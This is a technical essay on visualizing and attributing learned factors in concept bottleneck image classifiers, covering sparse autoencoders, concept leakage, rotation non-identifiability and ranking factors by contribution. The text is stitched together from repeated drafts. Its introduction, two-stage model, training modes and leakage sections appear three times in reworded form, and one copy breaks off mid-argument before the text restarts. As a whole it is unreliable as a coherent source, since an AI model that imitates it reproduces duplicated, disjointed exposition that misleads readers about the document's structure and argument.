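# Visualization and attribution methods for learned factors in concept-based classifiers

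## Concept-based classifiers and factors without names

A concept-based classifier is a machine-learning model that first computes a layer of intermediate factors from the input, then predicts a class from those factors. In a classifier for bird photographs, one factor might track yellow heads and another black wings, and the model would combine their values into a score for each species. A person can inspect these factors one at a time, whereas with the inner layers of an ordinary neural network it is not obvious where to start.

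That benefit depends on knowing what each factor responds to. Some factors come with a human label, but for many, someone has to work out the meaning afterwards. Visualization methods display images that activate a factor, and attribution methods score the parts of an image by how much they account for the factor's value. Nearly all the evidence about both kinds of method comes from image classifiers. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on concept-based classifiers and finds that over 80% deal with images alone.

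### The two-stage model

The usual notation, f(g(x)), comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The encoder g takes an image x and returns k numbers, c₁ to c_k, one per factor. The head f turns those numbers into class scores. The number c_j is the activation of factor j on that image. If the image can affect the prediction only by way of these k numbers, the model is a concept bottleneck model (CBM). Other concept-based classifiers let some information flow around the factor layer. The head is most often linear, so that the score of a class is a weighted sum:

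score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k + constant

Each product w_jc_j is the contribution of factor j to that class on that image.

For example, suppose a model receives a photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird, a North American marsh bird with a white patch on its black wing, perched on a reed. Three factors affect the score for the correct species, and the constant is zero.

| Factor | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
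|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow head" | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| "black wings" | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| factor 17 (no label) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The score is 6.5, and factor 17 supplies nearly half of it. "Yellow head" and "black wings" are named concepts. People labelled the training photographs for these attributes, and training penalised the encoder whenever its output disagreed with the labels. Factor 17 is a learned factor, shaped only by the training objectives. It may respond to the white wing patch or to reeds, both of which appear in this photograph.

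Bird examples are common in this literature because of CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species with attribute labels. The raw labels are noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species and kept 112 binary attributes. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", even in photographs where the wings are hidden. An encoder can match the label in those photographs only by using something other than the wings.

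Two further datasets, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, provide pixel-level outlines of object parts such as heads and tails. PartImageNet covers roughly 24,000 photographs from 158 ImageNet classes, and Pascal-Part covers the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC. With these outlines, researchers can compare the region a factor depends on with the region a person would mark.

A CBM can be trained on named concepts in three ways. Independent training fits the encoder to the concept labels and separately fits the head on the true concept labels. Sequential training fits the encoder first, then freezes it and fits the head on its outputs. Joint training fits both at once, minimising the class error plus λ times the concept error. The joint model approaches an ordinary classifier as λ shrinks towards zero and the sequential model as λ grows. On CUB, Koh and colleagues measured a species error of 24.0%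 for independent training, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint, against 17.5% for a standard network. Concept errors were close to 3% for all three training methods.

### Where learned factors come from

Knab and colleagues divide the field into top-down and bottom-up workflows. In the top-down workflow, people or a language model first list the concepts, and the encoder then learns to detect them. In the bottom-up workflow, an algorithm first finds recurring patterns in the data, and someone names them afterwards. Learned factors belong to the bottom-up workflow and can be produced in several ways.

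Some models learn their factors from scratch along with the classifier. An early example is the self-explaining neural network, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018. In addition to the class error, its loss includes a reconstruction term, which makes the factors retain enough information for a decoder to rebuild the whole image. A stability term keeps the factors' weights nearly constant around each image, so that one can treat them as local coefficients. A sparsity penalty keeps most factors at or near zero. The learned factors form a dictionary, a fixed set of patterns of which each image uses a few. The later VisCoIN connects such a dictionary to an image generator. Prototype networks replace the dictionary with scores for how similar an image is to patches of training images.

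A second option puts unlabelled units beside the named ones. In *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, Sawada and Nakamura (2022) kept the 112 CUB attributes, added 144 units with no labels, and trained everything jointly. For sparsity, they set the lower half of the unlabelled activations to zero on every image. The species error fell from 19.9% for the plain CBM to 17.7%, and with only 16 extra units it was 18.3%. I would not credit the whole gain to the extra units, because this model also computes new weights for each image, while the CBM uses one fixed set.

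## Concept-based classifiers and factors without names

A concept-based classifier is a machine-learning model that first computes a layer of intermediate factors from the input, then predicts a class from those factors. With photographs of birds, one factor might track yellow heads and another black wings, and the model would combine their values into a score for each species. These models are appealing because a person can inspect the factors one at a time, whereas there is no obvious place to start inspecting the inner layers of an ordinary neural network.

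That benefit depends on knowing what each factor responds to. Some factors come with a human label, but many do not, and someone has to work out what those mean. Visualization methods help by displaying images that activate a factor. Attribution methods score each part of an image by how much it accounts for the factor's value. Nearly all the evidence on both kinds of method comes from image classifiers. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, the best-known kind of concept-based classifier, and found that over 80% deal only with images.

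### The two-stage model

The usual notation, f(g(x)), comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The encoder g takes an image x and returns k numbers, c₁ to c_k, one per factor. The head f turns those numbers into class scores. The number c_j is the activation of factor j on that image. If the image can affect the prediction only by way of these k numbers, the model is a concept bottleneck model (CBM). Other concept-based classifiers let some information flow around the factor layer. The head is most often linear, so that the score of a class is a weighted sum:

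score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k + constant

Each product w_jc_j is the contribution of factor j to that class on that image.

Suppose a model receives a photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird perched on a reed. This North American marsh bird has a white patch on its black wing. Three factors affect the score of the correct species, and the constant term is zero.

| Factor | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
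|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow head" | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| "black wings" | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| factor 17 (no label) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The score is 6.5, and factor 17 supplies nearly half of it. "Yellow head" and "black wings" are named concepts, meaning that people labelled the training photographs for these attributes and training penalised the encoder whenever its output disagreed with the labels. Factor 17 is a learned factor, which the training objectives shaped without labels for it. It may respond to the white wing patch or to reeds, both of which appear in this photograph.

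Bird examples are common in this literature because of CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species with attribute labels. The raw labels are noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species and kept 112 binary attributes. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", even in photographs that hide the wings. An encoder can match the label on those photographs only by using something other than the wings.

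Two other datasets, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, provide pixel-level outlines of object parts, such as heads and tails. PartImageNet covers roughly 24,000 photographs from 158 ImageNet classes, and Pascal-Part covers the 20 object classes of the older PASCAL VOC collection. Researchers can use these outlines to compare the region a factor depends on with the region a person would mark.

A CBM can be trained on named concepts in three ways, and the choice affects how much the names can be trusted. Independent training fits the encoder to the true concept labels and separately fits the head on those same labels. Sequential training fits the encoder first, freezes it, and then fits the head on the encoder's outputs. Joint training fits both at once, minimising the class error plus λ times the concept error. The joint model approaches an ordinary classifier as λ shrinks towards zero and the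 sequential model as λ grows. On CUB, Koh and colleagues measured a species error of 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint, against 17.5% for a standard network. Concept errors were close to 3% in all three modes.

### Where learned factors come from

Knab and colleagues divide the field into two workflows. In the top-down workflow, people or a language model list the concepts, and the encoder then learns to detect them. In the bottom-up workflow, an algorithm finds recurring patterns in the data, and someone names them afterwards. Learned factors belong to the bottom-up workflow and can be produced in several ways.

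Some models learn their factors from scratch along with the classifier. An early example is the self-explaining neural network, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018. Its loss adds a reconstruction term, a stability term and a sparsity penalty to the class error. The reconstruction term favors factors from which a decoder can rebuild the image, so the factors must retain information about the whole image. The stability term keeps the factors' weights nearly constant around each image, so they can be treated as local coefficients. The sparsity penalty keeps most factors at or near zero. The learned factors form a dictionary, a fixed set of patterns of which each image uses a few. VisCoIN, a later model, connects such a dictionary to an image generator. Prototype networks instead use similarity scores to patches of training images as their factors.

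Another option is to add unlabelled units beside the named ones. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, kept the 112 CUB attributes, added 144 unlabelled units and trained everything jointly. To enforce sparsity, they kept the largest half of the unlabelled activations on each image and set the rest to zero. The species error fell to 17.7%, from 19.9% for the plain CBM, and was 18.3% with only 16 extra units. The extra units may not account for all of the improvement, because this model also computes new weights for each image, while the CBM uses one fixed set. The factors are also harder to inspect because the model cannot map them back to pixels. The original self-explaining network could not run on photographs of this size, so Sawada and Nakamura replaced its decoder with a small network that learns to tell matching pairs of factors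 and image features from mismatched ones.

It is also possible to leave a pretrained network as it is and look for factors inside it. Feed n images through the network, record p internal features for each, and stack the results into a table A with n rows and p columns. The task is then to approximate A by a product UCᵀ, where each column of C is a direction in feature space (a factor) and each row of U lists how much of every factor one image contains. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, following earlier work by Fel and colleagues, point out that several familiar methods solve this same problem under different constraints:

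- k-means clustering assigns each image to exactly one factor;
- principal component analysis requires the directions to be perpendicular;
- non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative entries in U and C;
- a sparse autoencoder computes U with a small network and allows only a few non-zero entries per image.

Schrodi and colleagues chose non-negative factorisation and put a sparse linear head on top. With 3,000 factors on ImageNet, their classifier reached 79.0% accuracy against 80.9% for the original network, using about 21 factors per image. On CUB it reached 74.6% against 76.7%, but it used about 81 of its 200 factors per image, which is a lot to read.

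The sparse autoencoder (SAE) has become the standard tool. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) give its usual form in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. An encoder maps the network's feature vector a to hidden activations h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(a − b_D) + b_E), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder maps them back to â = W_Dᵀh + b_D. Training minimises the squared difference between a and â plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations in h. The hidden layer is typically larger than the feature vector, up to four times larger in their experiments, and the penalty keeps most activations at zero for any one image.

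The hidden layer is large because individual units of a trained network are often polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated things, such as reeds and car grilles. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more features than they have units, so features must share units. An SAE is meant to give each feature its own unit, but whether a given SAE unit has a single meaning has to be checked case by case. De Santis and colleagues use a multimodal language model to name each SAE unit from ten activating and ten non-activating images, but they treat the name as "only a hypothesis" about the unit. They therefore have the language model label up to about 1,000 images for each name and train new units on those labels, instead of using the SAE layer as the bottleneck. This turns the learned factors into named concepts with machine-made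 labels.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, November 2026) introduces the newest variety, which is discrete. It adds an unlabelled variable z that takes one of K values, with K up to 200, and sits one step before the named concepts. Each value is a latent class, meaning a typical combination of concepts. The probability that concept j is present, given latent class k and image x, is σ(μ_j(x) + b_kj), where σ squashes any number into the range 0 to 1, μ_j(x) is the evidence from the image, and b_kj is a fixed parameter. The parameters b_k1, b_k2 and so on form a concept profile that one can read directly. For example, a class with high values for black wings and black underparts is a class of black birds. In a model trained on CUB, one such class contained mostly Brewer's blackbirds (56%), but also rusty blackbirds, an American crow and a groove-billed ani, birds from different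 families that are all uniformly black.

This profile is about as close as a learned factor comes to having a built-in description, but it is only partial. The image term μ_j(x) enters the same formula, so the profile alone does not determine which concepts the model predicts. Adding the same amount to b_kj for every class and subtracting it from μ_j(x) leaves the predictions unchanged, so only differences between profiles are meaningful. A separate part of the network decides which images fall into the class, and the profile does not show what that part uses in the image. The profile is also limited by the quality of the named concepts it is written in.

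### Why named concepts need checking too

A factor trained to match "yellow head" can carry information about the species beyond whether the head is yellow, which is called leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage using mutual information, I, which measures how much information one quantity carries about another. Task leakage occurs when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where C is the true concept label, Ĉ is the model's value for that concept, and Y is the class. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the model's value for one concept carries more information about another concept than the true label does, as when its value for "yellow head" carries more information about black wings than the true yellow-head label. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a closely related measure, the information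 that the continuous concept values carry about the class once the yes-or-no values are known.

Joint training encourages leakage because the class error pushes any useful information into the factors. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by reducing the factor layer to a single named concept. They compared each CBM with an oracle that predicts the class from the true concept label alone. The jointly trained CBM had much lower error than the oracle, which is possible only if its single factor carried information beyond the concept. Independently and sequentially trained CBMs performed about as well as the oracle.

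Sequential training is not safe either. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained an encoder to detect two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data from which they had removed every 4 and 5, so the correct answer was always no. They then froze the encoder and trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones using the two probabilities. The concept labels contain no information for that task, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. Each probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, and this distance varies with the shape of the digit. A head can use this variation even though nobody trained the encoder to supply it. I think the two studies do not really conflict.

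## Concept-based classifiers and factors without names

A concept-based classifier is a machine-learning model that first computes a layer of intermediate factors from the input, then predicts a class from those factors. With photographs of birds, one factor might track yellow heads and another black wings, and the model would combine their values into a score for each species. This design is appealing because a person can inspect the factors one at a time, whereas the inner layers of an ordinary neural network have no obvious place to start.

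That benefit depends on knowing what each factor responds to. Some factors come with a human label, but many do not, and someone has to work out their meaning afterwards. Visualization methods show images that activate a factor, while attribution methods score the parts of an image by how much they account for the factor's value. Nearly all the evidence about both comes from image classifiers. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, the best-known kind of concept-based classifier, and found that over 80% deal with images alone.

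### The two-stage model

The usual notation, f(g(x)), comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The encoder g takes an image x and returns k numbers, c₁ to c_k, one per factor. The head f turns those numbers into class scores. The number c_j is the activation of factor j on that image. If the image can affect the prediction only by way of these k numbers, the model is a concept bottleneck model (CBM). Other concept-based classifiers let some information flow around the factor layer. The head is most often linear, so that the score of a class is a weighted sum:

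score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k + constant

Each product w_jc_j is the contribution of factor j to that class on that image.

Suppose a model receives a photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird perched on a reed. This North American marsh bird has a white patch on its black wing. Three factors affect the score for the correct species, and the constant is zero.

| Factor | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
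|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow head" | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| "black wings" | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| factor 17 (no label) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The score is 6.5, and factor 17 supplies nearly half of it. "Yellow head" and "black wings" are named concepts because people labelled the training photographs for these attributes, and training penalised the encoder whenever its output disagreed with the labels. Factor 17 is a learned factor, which has no such labels and is shaped only by the training objectives. It might respond to the white wing patch or to the reeds, both of which appear in this photograph.

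Bird examples are common in this literature because of CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species with attribute labels. The raw labels are noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species and kept 112 binary attributes. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", even in a photograph that hides the wings. An encoder can predict the label for that photograph only by using something other than the wings.

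Two further datasets provide pixel-level outlines of object parts. PartImageNet outlines parts such as heads and tails in roughly 24,000 photographs from 158 ImageNet classes, and Pascal-Part covers the 20 object classes of the older PASCAL VOC collection. Researchers can use these outlines to compare the region a factor depends on with the region a person would mark.

The three ways to train a CBM on named concepts differ in how far one can trust the names. Independent training fits the encoder to the concept labels and separately fits the head on the true concept labels. Sequential training fits the encoder first, freezes it, and then fits the head on its outputs. Joint training fits both at once, minimising the class error plus λ times the concept error. The joint model approaches an ordinary classifier as λ shrinks towards zero and the sequential model as λ grows. On CUB, Koh and colleagues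 measured a species error of 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint, against 17.5% for a standard network. Concept errors were close to 3% in all three.

### Where learned factors come from

Knab and colleagues divide the field into two workflows. In the top-down workflow, people or a language model write the list of concepts, and the encoder then learns to detect them. In the bottom-up workflow, an algorithm finds recurring patterns in the data, and someone names them afterwards. Learned factors belong to the bottom-up workflow and can be produced in several ways.

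Some models learn their factors from scratch along with the classifier. An early example is the self-explaining neural network, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018. Its loss adds several terms to the class error. A reconstruction term encourages factors that retain enough information about the whole image for a decoder to rebuild it. A stability term keeps the weights nearly constant around each image, so that one can treat them as local coefficients. A sparsity penalty holds most factors at or near zero. The model therefore learns a dictionary, which is a fixed set of patterns, and each image uses a few of them. VisCoIN, a later related model, couples such a dictionary to an image generator. Prototype networks instead use an image's similarity scores to patches of training images as factors.

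Another option is to put unlabelled units beside the named ones. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, kept the 112 CUB attributes and added 144 unlabelled units, training everything jointly. For sparsity, they kept the largest half of the unlabelled activations on each image and set the rest to zero. The species error fell to 17.7%, from 19.9% for the plain CBM, and 16 extra units were enough to reach 18.3%. The extra units may not account for all of the improvement, because this model also computes new weights for each image, while the CBM uses one fixed set. The factors are also harder to visualize, because the model has no decoder to map them back to pixels. The original self-explaining network could not run on photographs of this size, so Sawada and Nakamura replaced its decoder with a small network that learns to tell matching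 pairs of factors and image features from mismatched ones.

It is also possible to leave a pretrained network as it is and look for factors inside it. Feed n images through the network, record p internal features for each, and stack the results into a table A with n rows and p columns. The task is then to approximate A by a product UCᵀ, where each column of C is a direction in feature space (a factor) and each row of U lists how much of every factor one image contains. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, following earlier work by Fel and colleagues, point out that several familiar methods solve this same problem under different constraints:

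- k-means clustering assigns each image to exactly one factor;
- principal component analysis requires the directions to be perpendicular;
- non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative entries in U and C;
- a sparse autoencoder computes U with a small network and allows only a few non-zero entries per image.

Schrodi and colleagues used non-negative factorisation with a sparse linear head on top. With 3,000 factors on ImageNet, their classifier reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for the original network, and used about 21 factors per image. On CUB, it reached 74.6%, compared with 76.7%, but used about 81 of its 200 factors per image, which is a lot for a person to read.

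Much recent work relies on the sparse autoencoder (SAE). De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) give its usual form in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. An encoder maps the network's feature vector a to hidden activations h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(a − b_D) + b_E), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder maps them back to â = W_Dᵀh + b_D. Training minimises the squared difference between a and â plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations in h. The hidden layer is typically larger than the feature vector, up to four times larger in their experiments, and the penalty keeps most of its activations at zero for any one image.

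The hidden layer is large because individual units of a trained network are often polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated things, such as reeds and car grilles. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more features than they have units, so features must share units. An SAE is meant to give each feature its own unit, but whether a given unit has a single meaning has to be checked case by case. De Santis and colleagues have a multimodal language model name each unit from ten images that activate it and ten that don't, but they treat the name as "only a hypothesis". So instead of using the SAE layer as the bottleneck, they turn the learned factors into named concepts by having the language model label up to about 1,000 images for each name and training new units on those labels.

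A more recent kind of learned factor is discrete. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, a preprint from November, adds an unlabelled variable that takes one of up to 200 values and sits one step before the named concepts. Each value is a latent class, which is a typical combination of concepts. The probability that concept j is present, given latent class k and image x, is σ(μ_j(x) + b_kj), where σ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, μ_j(x) is the evidence from the image, and b_kj is a fixed parameter. The parameters b_k1, b_k2, … form a concept profile that one can read directly. For example, a class with high values for black wings and black underparts is a class of black birds. In a model trained on CUB, one such class contained mostly Brewer's blackbirds (56%), but also rusty blackbirds, an American crow and a groove-billed ani. These birds are all uniformly black,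 though they come from different families.

Few learned factors come with as full a description as this profile, but it is still partial. The image term μ_j(x) enters the same formula, so the profile alone does not determine which concepts the model predicts. Adding the same amount to b_kj for every class and subtracting it from μ_j(x) leaves the predictions unchanged, so only differences between profiles are meaningful. A separate part of the network assigns images to the class, and the profile does not show which pixels that part depends on. The profile is also only as good as the named concepts it consists of.

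### Why named concepts need checking too

A factor trained to match "yellow head" can carry information about the species beyond whether the head is yellow, which the literature calls leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it with mutual information, I, which measures how much information one quantity carries about another. Let C be the true concept label, Ĉ the model's value for it, and Y the class. Task leakage occurs when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). Inter-concept leakage occurs when, for example, the model's value for "yellow head" carries more information about black wings than the true yellow-head label does. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a related measure, the information about the class that continuous concept values add to yes-or-no values.

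Joint training encourages leakage because the class error pushes any useful information into the factors. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by shrinking the factor layer to a single named concept. They compared each CBM with an oracle, a model that predicts the class from that concept's true label. The jointly trained CBM had much lower error than the oracle, so its single factor must have encoded more than the concept. Independently and sequentially trained CBMs performed about as well as the oracle.

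But sequential training can also leak information. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder to detect two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contained no 4s or 5s. They then froze the encoder and trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones using the two probabilities. Every concept label was "no", so the labels held no information for that task and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. This happened because a probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, and this distance varies with the shape of the digit. The head can use this variation even though nobody trained the encoder to supply it. This is compatible with the one-concept result, because a single number can carry little extra information, and Mahinpei and colleagues found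 that leakage grew with the number of concepts.

Independent training blocks this route, since the head is trained without the encoder's values. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes the drawback, a mismatch between the clean labels the head learns from and the noisy predictions it later has to use. Passing only yes-or-no values to the head is another remedy, but it also tends to reduce accuracy.

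Park tested how severe leakage can be by shuffling the concept labels across training images, so that they no longer described the images, and retraining several models on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. A CBM with yes-or-no concepts fell to 1% accuracy, which is chance. A label-free CBM, whose continuous concept values come from an image-and-text model rather than from human labels, still reached 65%, about what it achieves with the correct labels, so its predictions did not depend on the concept names.

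Adding unlabelled units does not necessarily keep extra information out of the named ones. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which the class depended on three independent concepts. Given labels for only two of them, a jointly trained CBM with two units still predicted the class almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network that received the two true labels scored only 0.875, so the CBM's two named units must also have encoded information about the third concept. Adding a third, unlabelled unit did not fix the problem. Across repeated runs, this unit did not consistently learn the missing concept, and it sometimes carried information about the two named ones. In designs like that of Sawada and Nakamura, we therefore cannot assume that named units encode only their named concepts or that unlabelled units encode only the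 missing ones.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model that uses only an incomplete list will be inaccurate. That seems right about accuracy, but even benign leakage means that a factor's name leaves out part of what the factor responds to.

### Three questions about one factor

Asking what a factor "means" combines three questions: which inputs go with a high activation, which parts of an input cause it, and how the factor affects the prediction. The answers can suggest different meanings, as they do for factor 17.

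Sorting photographs by a factor's activation shows only what the factor is associated with. If the top images for factor 17 all show reeds, the encoder could still be computing the factor entirely from the white wing patch of yellow-headed blackbirds, which live in reed beds. Finding the cause requires changing the image. If the activation stays at 2.0 after someone paints out the reeds, the reeds were not producing it on that photograph.

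Neither result measures the factor's effect on the species score. Measuring that requires the factor's weight or an intervention on the factor itself. Setting factor 17 to zero lowers the score from 6.5 to 3.5, a drop exactly equal to the factor's contribution. If its weight were zero, the factor would have no effect on this species, however clear its meaning. Koh and colleagues caution that such interventions show what the model would predict if a value inside it were different, not what would happen if the bird were different.

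### Why an axis need not mean anything

All three questions assume that it makes sense to ask about a single factor, which is not guaranteed for learned factors. For example, suppose a model with two factors and a linear head has activations (2, 0) on one photograph and weights (3, 1), so the score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees changes the activations to (1.41, 1.41) and the weights to (1.41, 2.83), but the score is still 2 + 4 = 6.

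The predictions are identical, but every factor has changed. Before the rotation, the first factor contributed 6 and the second 0, and now they contribute 2 and 4. If the original axes stood for yellow heads and white wing patches, each new axis is a mixture of the two. The same holds for any rotation and any number of factors, because rotating the factors and their weights together never changes the weighted sum. Where the encoder ends in a linear layer, that layer can absorb the rotation, so training on class labels alone does not favor one set of axes over another. Adding reconstruction does not fix this by itself, since a linear decoder can undo the rotation just as the head does. The size of an activation is also arbitrary, because doubling a factor and halving its weight leaves its contribution unchanged.

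Extra constraints reduce this freedom. A sparsity penalty on the sum of absolute activations is 2 for the original pair and 2.83 for the rotated one, so on this photograph it favours the original axes. (A penalty on the sum of squares would be 4 for both and favour neither.) But if the two attributes always appear together, with activations (1.41, 1.41), the rotation turns these into the sparser (0, 2), and the penalty favours a single merged factor for "yellow head with white wing patch". A sparsity penalty selects whichever combinations make the activations sparse, and those need not be the attributes a birder would list.

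A non-negativity constraint can rule out the rotation in a similar way. The rotation turns activations of (0, 2) into (−1.41, 1.41), which a non-negative model cannot produce, so one photograph with only the second attribute is enough to exclude it. Without such photographs, the rotation may remain possible. Requiring perpendicular directions, as principal component analysis does, still allows rotations unless the axes are also ordered by how much the data vary along them, and that variance has no particular connection to meaning. Concept labels fix an axis most directly, though the leakage described above still applies.

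Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a much more general version of the problem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Informally, a representation is disentangled if changing one underlying property of the scene changes only one factor. Their theorem assumes that the data come from two or more statistically independent underlying variables. Under this assumption, infinitely many invertible transformations of these variables preserve their joint distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere. The original and transformed variables generate the same distribution of images, so a method given only images cannot distinguish them, and the factors it finds are entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*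 (2020) stresses that unlimited data would not change this.

The theorem covers unsupervised methods and arbitrary generating processes. It does not rule out success when the data have helpful structure and the method has a built-in bias toward that structure. Nor does it apply directly to a concept-based classifier, which also sees class labels, although the rotation example shows that those labels may help very little. In practice, learning without labels looked unpromising. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, and found that random seeds and tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without access to the true variables.

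In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue that disentangled factors are not enough for a human reader. They argue for a stricter requirement, alignment, under which the factors must match the vocabulary of the particular person reading them. For example, a factor for "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor but gibberish to the patient.

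## Choosing a factor and collecting the images that activate it

A concept-based classifier can have thousands of learned factors, too many to study one by one. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) reports how many factors several recent models use on CUB's bird photographs. DN-CBM, whose factor layer is a sparse autoencoder, has 6,144 factors, of which about 615 are active on an average photograph. CFM, which also uses a sparse autoencoder, has 8,192, of which about 95 are active. Most of the active factors hardly affect the prediction. When Alshami and colleagues set factors to zero, starting with those that affected the class score most, the accuracy of most models dropped sharply after only a few removals, though CFM's declined more gradually. It therefore makes sense to begin with the factors on which a prediction depends.

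### Ranking factors by contribution

With a linear head, a factor's contribution to a class score is its activation times its weight, or α_k(x) = c_k(x) × w_k for factor k on image x. Suppose three factors have these values on one photograph:

| Factor | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Normalised contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
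| C | 1.0 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.00 |

Factor A is the most active and factor B has the largest weight, but factor C has the most influence on the score, which it lowers. Someone who sorted the factors by activation alone would study A first and might never examine C.

The last column follows Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024), in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, which introduced VisCoIN. They divide each contribution by the largest absolute contribution on the same image:

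r_k(x) = α_k(x) / max_l |α_l(x)|

The normalised score r_k(x) lies between −1 and 1. To rank factors for a whole class, the method averages r_k(x) over the images that the model assigns to that class. Normalising makes images comparable but discards the size of the contributions. On every image, at least one factor scores 1 or −1, even if all the contributions are tiny.

A contribution also measures a factor against an activation of zero, which may be an odd baseline. If factor A averages 1.9 across the dataset, its activation of 2.0 here adds only 0.4 × (2.0 − 1.9) = 0.04 to the class score relative to an average photograph. A contribution also covers only one class. If a rival species has the same weight of 0.4 on factor A, the factor raises both scores by 0.8 and has no effect on which species scores higher. Multiplying the activation by the difference between the two weights shows how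 much the factor favors one species over the other.

### Which number to explain

The "activation" of a factor can refer to several different numbers, and they do not always give the same top images.

Many models pass each factor through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range 0 to 1. Raw values of 4 and 8 become 0.982 and 0.9997. The order of the images stays the same, but a viewer who sees only the sigmoid values would think the two images activate the factor nearly equally. The choice between using the value before or after the sigmoid matters more for attribution maps that use gradients, because the sigmoid is almost flat at such values. Contributions must use whichever number the head receives, since the weight applies to that number.

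A factor may also start out as a spatial map. In VisCoIN, each factor is a small grid of non-negative values, one per image region, which the model pools into a single number before the linear head. Mean and maximum pooling can rank images very differently. On a 7 × 7 grid, for example, a photograph with 9.8 in one cell and zero elsewhere has a mean of 0.2 and a maximum of 9.8. A photograph with 0.5 in every cell has a mean and maximum of 0.5, so it ranks higher by the mean but lower by the maximum. Mean pooling tends to favour textures and backgrounds that fill the frame, while maximum pooling favours small parts such as an eye. The safest choice is the pooling that the model itself uses, because only that number affects the prediction.

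Some models represent a concept by a vector. In the tests by Alshami and colleagues, for example, the concept embedding model (CEM) gives each named concept 16 numbers, and the head receives all of them. To get the concept's contribution to a class score, the head multiplies each number by that class's weight for it and adds the products. One can sort images by this sum, but the ranking depends on the class. A direction that raises the score of one species may lower the score of another, so a single set of top images cannot represent both.

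### Collecting the images

The basic procedure is simple:

1. Run a set of images through the encoder and record the factor's value on each.
2. Sort the images by that value and keep the highest, typically 10 to 100.
3. If the factor has a spatial map, enlarge the map to the size of the photograph and lay it over the image.
4. Add images from the middle and bottom of the range.
5. Write down a hypothesis, then look for images that fit it but have a low activation, and for images that do not fit it but have a high one.

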